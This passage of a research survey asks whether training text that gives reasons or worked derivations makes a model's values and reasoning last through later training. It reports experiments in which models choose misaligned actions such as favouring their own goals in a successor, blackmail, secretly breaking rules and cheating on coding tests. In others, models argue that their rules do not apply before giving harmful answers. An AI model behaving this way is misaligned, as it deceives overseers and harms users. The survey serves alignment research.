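The content of the RL stage also matters. In a separate experiment, researchers started from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 and changed some of the RL environments, most of which consisted of a harmful request in a chat. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts but left the user's message unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model improved noticeably faster on the honeypots. A developer can therefore reduce this kind of misbehaviour through RL without adding any explanations.

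### Stories about other AIs, with their reasons

Training on mathematics and code neither rewards nor punishes most of the behavior a constitution prescribes. OpenAI used data from an earlier study to test whether documents about well-behaved AIs keep their effect after such training.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AIs behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. These documents include news articles, research papers and film summaries, and each describes what the AI chose and why it avoided the alternative.

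Each test question offers two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers wrote documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions and held out another 1,503 questions drawn from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training in conversation.

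| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

All the models were then trained on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, both of which included safety examples. With a prompt describing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues describe the effect as dampened but persistent. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the earlier training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. After the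 later training, the misaligned rates were 15.2% for the late version and 13.2% for the full version.

They did not test reasoning-focused RL or tasks that require tools, which their models were too weak to handle. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to test both. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised training and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or amplify the documents' effect.

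On the two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The researchers also say that the harm from the documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear during reasoning training.

The order did not hold on less similar tests. OpenAI ran seven evaluations in chat form, covering deception, compliance with its Model Spec, willingness to remove safety checks and other behaviour. On five of them, the copies trained on documents about aligned and misaligned AIs scored about the same. The copy trained on documents about aligned AIs did better on a blackmail scenario, while the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better on a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs. On all seven, both scored at least as well as the copy trained without the documents.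 The researchers suggest that training on text about AI safety may have helped by making the subject more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in the documents behaved.

In the agent tests, models could break rules secretly or cheat on coding tasks that had no honest solution. The copy trained on aligned AIs did best on two of these tests and worst on another. The three copies' average scores across all the tests did not differ significantly.

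The documents gave reasons for the AIs' choices, so including reasons did not guarantee that the lesson would transfer. But the experiment can't show that the reasons were useless, because no copy of the model was trained on the same stories without them. The documents about misaligned AIs also gave reasons, but for the opposite choices. One published example is a news feature that tries to explain why an AI monitor keeps quiet about a security flaw. A model might learn from such a document what a failure looks like, which could make it easier for RL to train the failure away. OpenAI offers a similar hypothesis for why these documents sometimes improved behaviour, but did not test it.

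*Constitutional midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) used material about a constitution instead of stories about invented AIs. According to a notice from the University of Oxford, the models were less likely to blackmail, but some other benefits did not last as well, particularly when the models faced pressure or conflicting values. Including constitutional content seemed to matter more than how the researchers structured it.

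### Unrelated instructions and code

Much smaller experiments on animal welfare show that the effect of documents can fade quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that favour concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions and answers with the same message. They then trained both on general instruction data unrelated to animals. Their benchmark, ANIMA, contains questions such as how to manage wildlife on a farm. A judge model marks each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considers the animals' interests and suggests less harmful options.

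| Unrelated examples in later training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The first 2,500 examples removed most of the advantage, and after 5,000 the difference was no longer significant. Oddly, both scores rose in the second half of the table. Unrelated data seems to have made the models more considerate of animals, and the researchers suspect this happened because the later data differs in form from their own questions and answers. In another experiment, general instruction data raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. ANIMA therefore probably measures skill at answering questions as well as concern for animals, so changes in the score don't reflect values alone.

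The starting comparison was also uneven, because the first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times as many as the second copy's 0.19 million. The paper lists as a contribution that the gains survive later fine-tuning, but the table contradicts this. The claim has some support from a different test, in which a model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards humans than a model trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained significant after instruction training.

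The documents contain little moral argument. The researchers avoided telling the model to care about animals. Instead, they presented concern for animal welfare as something competent institutions practise, and linked it to benefits such as efficiency and innovation. These are practical reasons at most, so the results don't show how long the effects of an explicit moral explanation would last.

The type of later training may matter more than the amount. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on the English questions in a newer version of ANIMA. They then trained one copy on 5,000 general helpfulness examples, such as brainstorming and summarising, and another on 5,000 coding examples. The score fell to 35.7% after the helpfulness training, but after the coding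 training it was 65.2%, not significantly different from the starting score.

Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness data interferes more because it also teaches a model how to answer people's questions and give opinions, while coding draws on largely separate parts of what the model has learned. They did not check this by examining the models' internal activity. Another possibility is that the helpfulness data was poor and made the model answer worse in general, which would lower its ANIMA score even if its values stayed the same. Two of 20 sampled answers from the copy trained on that data contained garbled text. Its score on control questions, which test whether a model avoids showing concern for things that plainly can't suffer, fell from 56% to 22%, while the coding copy's score rose to 78%.

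A second experiment used RL with a different set of helpfulness prompts, and the helpfulness copy again scored lower than the coding copy, at 15.4% versus 30.3%. Both scores had dropped a lot. But the copies had different reward models, which may account for some of the gap. The researchers also didn't test a third subject, such as mathematics, to show whether coding data is unusually safe or helpfulness data unusually harmful. And they didn't give the same later training to a model that had never read the animal documents, which would have shown how much each dataset changes the score when there is no midtrained value to erode.

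The two animal studies found different effects from RL. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, general instruction data greatly reduced compassion but RL for helpfulness did not. Seawell and colleagues saw their largest drop after RL for helpfulness. Both groups used an OpenAssistant reward model of the same type, but their documents and prompts differed, and neither paper explains the difference in results.

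### Training that rewards breaking the rules

Khursheed and colleagues later trained their models in ways that worked directly against the constitutions. Their main results compare gpt-oss-20b as OpenAI released it with models that had learned a constitution through documents, example answers and RL, a process the researchers call character training. The study also compares the three constitutions with one another.

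The model must follow the "assigned rules" only because its constitution assigns them, so it learns why it must obey but not what any rule is for. This version received the same character training as the others. Comparing the bare rules with the rules grounded in loyalty to America comes closest to testing the effect of reasons.

In the experiment that rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of held-out requests before RL and 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% after 60 steps and were about as harmful as gpt-oss-20b by 120 steps. When the researchers also rewarded the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

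The constitution therefore slowed the change but did not prevent it. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted the change about as much, so the slowing did not depend on that rule, and the reason behind the rule probably helped little. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their chain of thought that their rules did not apply, as when one called a shiv "just a small weapon". gpt-oss-20b did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

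The other experiment used coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. After RL on these tasks, gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. The models with assigned and value-based rules differed no more than repeat runs of the same training did. The researchers left out the model with bare rules, so this experiment compares two motives but can't show what either adds to a bare rule.

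Some effects of the character training lasted in behaviour that RL did not reward. After learning to cheat at coding, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting certain phrases. After learning to answer harmful requests, they lied barely more than before on an honesty test, while gpt-oss-20b lied more. Their preference for American cheeses mostly survived both kinds of RL, but their broader preference for America often faded, even though one of the constitutions derived every other rule from it. If a general value held a set of rules in place, one would expect it to outlast a specific preference about cheese.

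The RL was artificial because every coding task allowed cheating. In their experiment with the Charter, Baines and colleagues got a similar result with much milder pressure. Fine-tuning examples that conflicted with the documents were enough to erase what the documents had taught, although they made up only about 2% of the total.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

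| Study | Text that taught the values | Model | Later training | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about Claude's constitution | Haiku class | RL for harmlessness | Honeypots, constitution questions, broad assessment | Advantage persisted |
| Tice and colleagues | Up to 5.5 billion tokens about AIs making choices | 6.9 billion parameters | Conversations and paired answers, some about safety | Two-option questions | Weaker but persistent |
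| OpenAI | 340 million tokens of the same kind | Size of o4-mini | Reasoning training, no safety data | Two-option questions, chat, agent tasks | Clear only on the two-option questions |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | About 2,500 documents | 8 billion parameters | 5,000 general examples | Open questions about animals | Advantage gone |
| Seawell and colleagues | 3,000 documents | 8 billion parameters | General or coding data | Open questions about animals | Lost with general data, kept with coding examples |
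| Khursheed and colleagues | 25 million tokens of documents, then examples and RL | 20 billion parameters | RL that rewards breaking rules | Harmful requests, cheating, honesty | Lost where RL opposed it, partly kept elsewhere |

What later training rewarded explains much of the difference between these results. The effects survived most clearly when RL rewarded harmlessness and failed most clearly when it rewarded harm. This doesn't explain OpenAI's result, since training on mathematics and code doesn't reward deception or blackmail as such. Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further training for capabilities, so reasoning training doesn't always remove what a model learned about behaving well. However, Schoen and colleagues trained models to reason about a written policy, whereas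 OpenAI's models had only read stories.

Differences between the tests explain more of the disagreement. Tice and colleagues used only two-option questions, and on those OpenAI found the same order. The two studies conflict only if one expects an effect on such questions to carry over to an agent with tools. After later training, a model that never learned to apply a lesson to agent tasks will fail those tests, and so will a model that learned to and then forgot. Testing the models on the same tasks before and after the later training would show which of these happened.

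The documents may also have differed in whom they described. Kutasov and colleagues wrote about Claude, the assistant the model is meant to become, while Tice and colleagues wrote about many fictional AIs. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, documents that linked compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents about animal welfare that never mentioned AI. But Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misalignment with stories about invented AIs, at least before RL, so a model can learn from characters that don't share its name.

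The amount of text may also help explain why some effects lasted and others faded, since it ranged from about 5 million tokens to 5.5 billion. A few thousand documents may be too few for their effect to survive training on thousands of unrelated examples. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI used nearly as much text as Tice and colleagues did in the versions of their experiment that added documents only near the end. The order of training is a less convincing explanation. *Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests that its effect faded because the researchers started from a model that could already hold conversations, whereas Tice and colleagues started from scratch. But the researchers also saw general instruction data sharply reduce compassion in an experiment that they describe as starting from a base model.

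No one has tested any of these explanations directly by changing one of the differences and keeping the rest fixed. It would be especially informative to put a model trained on the constitution documents through reasoning training without safety data, or to put one trained on OpenAI's stories through RL for harmlessness.

There is even less evidence on whether reasons make an effect last longer. Only Khursheed and colleagues gave the same later training to models taught rules with and without a reason, and they tested a single unusual reason. Li and colleagues' models would be a good starting point for another test, because the versions with reasons and with sub-rules already match in length. Researchers could train both on the same mathematics and code, then check whether the models that had learned the reasons still reinterpret their rules less often.

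## Worked derivations in training text and reasoning skill

Developers train models on mathematics and code because this makes the models better at reasoning, although it can also weaken what they have learned about values. Text in these subjects can give an answer alone ("The journey takes 3 hours") or include a derivation ("The train covers 240 km at 80 km/h, so the journey takes 3 hours"). To find out whether models learn more from derivations, researchers have traced models' answers back to training documents and trained models on different versions of the same text.

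### Tracing answers back to documents

The direct way to measure how much a document matters would be to remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. The calculation finds the direction in which a document pushes the model's parameters, and whether a small move in that direction makes a given answer more or less probable:

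$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, \theta)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, $\mathcal{L}(x, \theta)$ is the model's error in predicting document $x$, and $\nabla_\theta$ describes how each changes with the parameters $\theta$. The matrix $H$ accounts for the rest of the training data, which constrains some parameters more than others. A score of 1 means adding the document would make the answer about 2.7 times as probable.

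In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or a linear equation. For every question, they ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents by influence and searched the 500 most influential for the answer.

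| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the answer to a step in documents that ranked below the top 500, so the mathematical answers were not simply missing from the data. The highly ranked documents often showed a method. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for every slope question included at least one that calculated a slope in code or mathematical notation. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas factual questions mostly depended on separate documents.

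Layout explains some of this overlap. In Ruis and colleagues' examples, the influence scores for two questions with the same procedure and layout correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.55 for two that shared the mathematical task but not the layout. They also saw no sign that documents about one type of problem helped with another, such as documents about linear equations helping with questions about slopes.

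The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the sample contained many of the answers, and those answers had little influence. They also left out the fine-tuning data, although the models that wrote the answers had been fine-tuned. A ranking of existing documents can't show what would have happened if the same documents had given only answers. The researchers suggest that developers concentrate on text that demonstrates procedures instead of trying to cover every case, but testing that advice requires training models on different text.

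A later study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), pretrained transformers on sequences generated by simple algorithms. Different types of sequence improved different algorithmic skills, which fits the narrow transfer that Ruis and colleagues saw.

### Training on arguments and written rationales

For an earlier paper, *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2021) trained three versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on short arguments. The largest they used had 762 million parameters. A program generated thousands of valid arguments, such as "Every violinist is a swimmer. Anna is a violinist. Therefore, Anna is a swimmer."

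Some models were trained on only three forms of argument. The first applies a general rule to an individual, as in the example. The second reverses a rule, so that "every violinist is a swimmer" gives "whoever is not a swimmer is not a violinist". The third chains two rules together. Other models were trained on eight basic forms or on all 71 variants. The models were tested on completing the conclusion of a new argument.

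| What the model wrote | Original GPT-2 | Trained, on forms absent from its training | Trained, on forms in its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final term | 21.4% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| Correct final term, with "not" where needed | 10.7% | 60.3% | 99.9% |
| The opposite of the correct conclusion | 1.5% | 16.9% | 0.0% |

The models therefore learned something that carried over to new forms, but they also wrote the opposite conclusion more often on those forms. They had particular trouble with negation. Training also raised accuracy by 5 to 17 points on a general test of whether one sentence follows from another, but it made no difference on two harder reasoning tests, which included questions from a Chinese civil service exam.

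The original GPT-2 had not been trained on text of this kind, so some of the improvement may come from learning how the arguments are worded. Training a control model on the same sentences, but with conclusions that don't follow, could have tested this. Betz and colleagues also trained models with the same structure but random starting parameters. These did not improve, so the training seems to have built on skills that GPT-2 already had.

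Researchers have also trained small models on both the answers to a task and explanations of those answers, or rationales, written by large models. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TOW*, cite Hsieh and colleagues (2023) as an example. The experiment on rating conversations by Shah and colleagues belongs to this line of work, and it found that even replacing the explanations with random words gave part of the benefit.

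Other ways of using rationales have had less consistent results. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four small models to direct more attention to words that people had highlighted as justifying a label, such as "greatest" in a positive film review. This sometimes helped a model classify texts on new topics, but the results varied by task and model. The words that were most informative to a model were not the ones that improved it most. This method changes how a model weighs its input and adds no text to predict, so the results are only indirect evidence about derivations. Kamp and colleagues also review earlier work with mixed results, including a study in which rationales did not necessarily help on unfamiliar material.

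### Conclusions that the text never states

A text can contain everything needed for a conclusion without stating it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash draws such conclusions from its training text. They used invented words so that the model couldn't already know the answers. One training example gives two premises:

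1. All glon are yomp.
2. All troff are glon.

A training text might state that all troff are glon and that all glon are yomp, but not the conclusion that all troff are yomp. Training on this text makes a model more likely to write "glon" after "All troff are" and "yomp" after "All glon are". No token in the text directly rewards the model for writing "yomp" after "All troff are", so the model can predict the text well without combining the premises. If both premises are in the prompt, the model can combine them while it answers.

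Fine-tuning on such examples raised performance somewhat above chance. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that association explains part of this gain, since a model may link "troff" to "yomp" because each occurs with "glon". Association fails when the premises don't support a conclusion. For example, nothing follows from "All glon are yomp" and "Some yomp are troff" about whether any glon are troff. The model did much better when the researchers put the training examples in the prompt.

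The difference was larger on one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. After training on sentences that gave the name first, the model had to choose the right name for a description from four options. It was almost always wrong, because it tended to pick names that had come after descriptions elsewhere in its training. With the same sentences in the prompt instead, the model was almost always right.

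The researchers then used the model's ability to reason from a prompt to improve its training text. They asked it to rephrase and reverse single sentences, or gave it the whole dataset and asked what followed from one document. They added its responses to the training text and fine-tuned again. The model then did nearly as well on the celebrity test as it had with the prompt, and better on several other tests.

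In a larger set of invented facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, some categories appeared in training only with the group they belonged to, and inferences about these remained very hard even with this method. Reversals in this set were less of a problem, and ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance, probably because the model could also reach the answer through related facts. The main experiments used one model, and the nonsense words may have affected its performance.

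Much of the text that Lampinen and colleagues added consisted of conclusions, such as "All troff are yomp", which is a bare assertion when given without reasons. The results therefore show that a developer may need to state both a fact and its consequences, but not that a derivation teaches more than its conclusion. Researchers could test that by training one model on the added conclusion alone and another on the conclusion with its premises and a "therefore", using neutral text to equalise the length.

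But stating a fact plainly isn't always the best way to teach it. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Li and Wu invented countries, their capitals and the animals those cities were famous for. One set of sentences stated each fact in ten different ways. In another set, the reader had to infer each fact. For example, using real places, a passage might assign the colours red, green and blue to London, Paris and Rome, then say that France's capital is green, so the reader has to infer that Paris is the capital of France.

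Llama 3 8B learned to answer simple questions perfectly from either the plain statements or the indirect passages. When a question required two facts, such as which animal a country's capital is famous for, its accuracy was 38.8% after training on the plain statements and 92.5% after training on the indirect passages. The difference was nearly the same for a model with 70 billion parameters.

In a plain statement, a model can predict "Paris" just by learning that it often appears near "France" and "capital". To predict "green" in the indirect passage, it has to connect the capital with the right city. The results of Lampinen and colleagues are compatible with this, since their added text also made the model predict words that depend on an inference. Neither experiment supports spelling out every step regardless of what the model has to predict. Zhang and colleagues used only 20 pairs of facts,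 and their indirect passages also mentioned other cities and colours, which might have helped in some other way.

### Putting omitted steps back

People leave out steps that readers can supply, a habit that researchers call reporting bias. Someone might write that a lunch began at noon and lasted two hours, so a guest missed the 1:30 train. They would rarely add that noon plus two hours is 2:00, and that 2:00 is later than 1:30. A model trained on the sentence gets the conclusion without these intermediate steps.

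Xu and colleagues tried to restore such steps by inserting "thoughts of words". They took 6,000 documents of mathematical and general web text, about 8 million tokens, and selected 15 words at random from each. They gave GPT-4o only the text before each word, and it wrote a thought about what should come next and guessed the word. Hiding the word kept GPT-4o from writing a thought that merely repeated it. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the thought with the actual word and shortened the thought if it fitted. The researchers then inserted the thought into the document just before the word. Words that couldn't be predicted from the context were only labelled as unpredictable.

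The researchers trained five models on these documents and other copies of the models on the same documents without the thoughts. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and average accuracy across GSM8K and three other reasoning tests.

| Model | GSM8K, plain text | GSM8K, with thoughts | Average, plain text | Average, with thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 20.2% | 47.2% | 53.9% |
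| Llama 2 7B | 4.9% | 6.5% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.3% | 40.0% | 51.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 11.7% | 58.7% | 61.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 3.0% | 3.5% | 24.2% | 26.8% |

All the averages rose, but only Llama 3 8B improved greatly at mathematics, and Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse at it. The GSM8K scores may partly measure whether a model writes its answer in a form that can be scored. Its developer's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B scores about 90% on these problems, so 13.9% probably understates the model's ability.

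The amount of text doesn't explain the gain. Llama 3 8B scored 40.0% on GSM8K with the shortened thoughts, which brought the documents to 9.8 million tokens, and 34.4% with the original thoughts, which brought them to 13.6 million. The thoughts still varied in quality. In a sample of 200, people disagreed with GPT-4o-mini's decision to accept a thought in about a quarter of cases.

### Adding generated reasoning to pretraining text

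Xu and colleagues used very little text by the standards of pretraining. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, used more and included better controls. They regard a document as the compressed result of its author's thinking, and had GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning behind each passage. They then continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages with these thoughts added. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same pages without thoughts, on paraphrases of those pages, or on new pages. Each copy trained on 8 billion tokens in total, so most of them went through their text several times. The tests included MATH, a set of competition problems.

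| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New pages, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Passages with their own thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Models trained on paraphrases with reasoning steps did much better than models trained on paraphrases without them, although a single model wrote both sets from the same pages. This is good evidence that worked reasoning in training text improves mathematical skill, and that varied wording alone doesn't explain the improvement.

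The row with unrelated passages is close to a control that the experiments on rules lack, in which each rule comes with the reason for a different rule. Pairing the thoughts with unrelated passages lowered the score by only 3 points on MATH but by 13 on GSM8K. Even these drops may overstate the value of matching thoughts to passages. During testing, the model trained on matching thoughts wrote its working between the special markers that had enclosed the thoughts in training. When the researchers made it write its working as ordinary text, it scored 20.3% on MATH and 23.0% on GSM8K, about the same as the model trained on mismatched thoughts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on worked reasoning, even when it doesn't match the passage, and from having a familiar place to write it, more than from learning why a particular passage is true.

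Some of the gain could also come from imitating GPT-4o-mini, which is much more capable than TinyLlama. To reduce this dependence, Ruan and colleagues had their model write its own thoughts after a short period of training on GPT-4o-mini's. It wrote four candidates $z$ for each passage $x$, and a program chose one at random with probability proportional to

$$w = \frac{p(z, x)}{q(z \mid x)}$$

where $p(z, x)$ is the probability the model gives to the thought and the passage together, and $q(z \mid x)$ is the probability that it would write this thought after seeing the passage. The weight is high for a simple thought that makes the passage easy to predict, and lower for one that the model would have written anyway. Training on the chosen thoughts produced a better model, which then wrote the next set. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and stayed above those of models trained on the raw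 text.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, tested the idea at a larger scale. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The first trained on ordinary web documents, and the second on documents followed by an expert-style analysis that Qwen3-8B had written. The second model scored 50.1% on GSM8K and 21.8% on MATH, compared with 19.2% and 9.1% for the first. It also did better on tests of general knowledge and reading, although its training data contained only about a third as many documents.

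Here the analysis comes after the document, so the model learns from predicting the analysis but can't use it to predict the document. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, put each thought before the word it explains. A more recent variant, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), has a model insert thoughts at suitable points throughout a passage without changing the original words.

The two models were trained on the same number of tokens, but the second probably needed about three times as much computing in total because its analyses had to be generated first. Generating them took about 20,000 hours on A100 chips. Training each model took roughly 10,000 hours on the same chips, assuming typical efficiency and the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, or about $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Wang and colleagues estimate that their method reaches a given level of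 performance with a third as many training tokens, so in a single training run the computing needed to generate the analyses could cancel the saving. The method makes more sense for a developer who can reuse the analyses or is running out of good text. When the researchers limited both models to 10 billion tokens of original documents, the ordinary model soon stopped improving much, while the one trained with analyses kept improving.

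They also trained existing models on 100 billion tokens of this text, then fine-tuned them on 350,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3.2 3B solved 18.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 5.8% after fine-tuning on the worked solutions alone. But the comparison models got no other text in place of the 100 billion tokens, so this difference also includes the effect of training on more mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B, whose original training probably included more reasoning, gained less. Its score on one mathematics competition fell from 28.0% to 25.0%, and its score on one of two programming tests didn't change.

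### Why better reasoning is not a better value

These results do not show that explained rules also work better than bare ones. The answer to a mathematics problem depends on the steps, so a model that writes the steps correctly will usually reach the right answer. But a model can state the reason for a rule correctly and still break the rule, as Baines and colleagues' models did when they quoted the Charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

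The tests also differ in that the agentic misalignment evaluation gives a model an incentive to choose an answer it can recognize as wrong, while GSM8K problems don't. Skill at reasoning could even make a model behave worse, since it needs some of that skill to argue that a rule doesn't apply, as the models in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment often did before giving harmful answers.

A model still needs reasoning skill to apply a reason to a new case. When the marketing firm asks the library's assistant who borrowed a guide to bankruptcy, the model has to connect the reason for the privacy rule with the request, much as it has to connect two premises about glon and troff. If it reveals the names, it may have missed the connection, or it may have seen the connection and given the names anyway. A researcher could tell these failures apart by asking the model in one conversation what the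 library's reason implies about the firm's request, and letting it answer the firm in another.

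## Measuring how much of a corpus gives reasons

Writers often leave out steps in their reasoning, but they also explain a lot, so a developer who plans to add reasons to a corpus would want to know how many it already contains. A pretraining corpus has billions of documents, too many for people to read, so researchers train small models to label them.

### From a rubric to billions of labels

The usual procedure has five steps:

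1. Write a rubric that defines the labels, with examples and rules for borderline cases.
2. Have a large language model apply the rubric to a sample of documents.
3. Train a much smaller model on the resulting labels.
4. Run the small model over the whole corpus.
5. Take some documents that the small model did not train on, and compare its labels with reference labels from people or a stronger model.

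The small model makes the fourth step practical. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model label 104.6 million web pages, then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a sample of those labels. The large model needed about 2,000 tokens of instructions and wrote almost 800 tokens per page. The small one needs no instructions, writes about 50 tokens per page, and is roughly 50 times as fast. Even so, labelling 23.6 billion pages took about a week on 512 chips.

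### Why counting "because" doesn't work

Counting words that introduce reasons, such as "because", "since" and "therefore", would take much less work, but it would miss the many reasons given without such a word. The explained version of the library rule has none, and readers have to infer that its second sentence, about people who stop borrowing, is the reason for the first.

Counting words like "because" and "since" also picks up phrases that give no reason. In "since 1987", the word marks a time, and an advertisement that ends "Because every pot matters" makes no claim for the slogan to support. A grammar lesson on conjunctions would score higher than most philosophy texts because it repeats these words as examples. The method would also need a different word list for each language in the corpus.

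Expressions of doubt, or hedges, raise a similar problem because text can have the wording of a well-supported claim without the support. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 150 argumentative texts by people with 75 by language models, and separated hedges that tie a claim to some evidence from hedges that only sound careful. The language models used the second kind about twice as often as people did for the same amount of text. The study is small and concerns hedges rather than reasons.

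### Five levels of reasoning

In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to label documents in 57 languages. The models give each document 18 labels, including ones for writing quality, commercial bias and the presence of personal information. One label, "reasoning indicators", has five levels.

| Level | Definition | What the rubric looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | "Complex reasoning and systematic analysis" | Multi-step arguments, several perspectives or variables, conclusions from evidence |
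| Explanatory | "Clear explanations with logical flow" | How or why something works, with clear causes and effects |
| Basic reasoning | "Simple logical connections" | Some links between ideas, simple causes and effects |
| Minimal | "Limited reasoning, mostly descriptive" | Mostly facts about what is the case, with little on why or how |
| None | "No clear reasoning present" | Lists, simple narratives, pure description |

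A labeller checks the levels from highest to lowest and assigns the first that fits. A document is analytical if it contains a proof, a derivation or a multi-step argument with intermediate claims. It is explanatory if it has none of these but shows why or how through cause and effect. If it gives only one-step justifications, it is basic reasoning, and everything else is minimal or none.

The rubric separates procedures from reasoning. A recipe that only lists actions doesn't count as reasoning, however many steps it has. It starts to count when the text connects the actions through logic, evidence or constraints, as in "Add the tomatoes last, or the acid will keep the beans hard". Likewise, in mathematics, a bare final answer is minimal and a solution with intermediate equations is analytical.

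The scale still covers more than reasons for claims, rules and actions. An article on how a pump works can be explanatory without justifying anything. A researcher also has to decide which level of the scale counts as giving reasons. Starting at "basic reasoning" would include a document with a single one-step justification, while starting at "explanatory" would probably exclude most documents that state a rule and add one sentence about its purpose.

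The rubric also shares some of the problems of counting words. It suggests rating a document as at least explanatory if it has five or more cue words, such as "because", "thus" or "theorem", per 1,000 tokens. If this rule is applied literally, a 200-token page qualifies with one "because". The large models that produced the training labels were given the full rubric, so the small models may share some of this weakness, though it is unclear how much the rule affected the labels.

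### How well the small models agree with the reference

Idahl and colleagues tested their models on 3,000 documents, with labels from Gemini 3 Pro as the reference. For labels with ordered levels they used quadratic weighted kappa,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of documents that the small model puts at level $i$ and the reference puts at level $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share one would expect if the two chose independently, each using the levels as often as it actually does. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

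The largest of the three models, with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.779, and the smallest scored 0.729. Each score is an average across 17 properties and combines kappa with two other measures, so agreement on reasoning indicators alone could be noticeably higher or lower.

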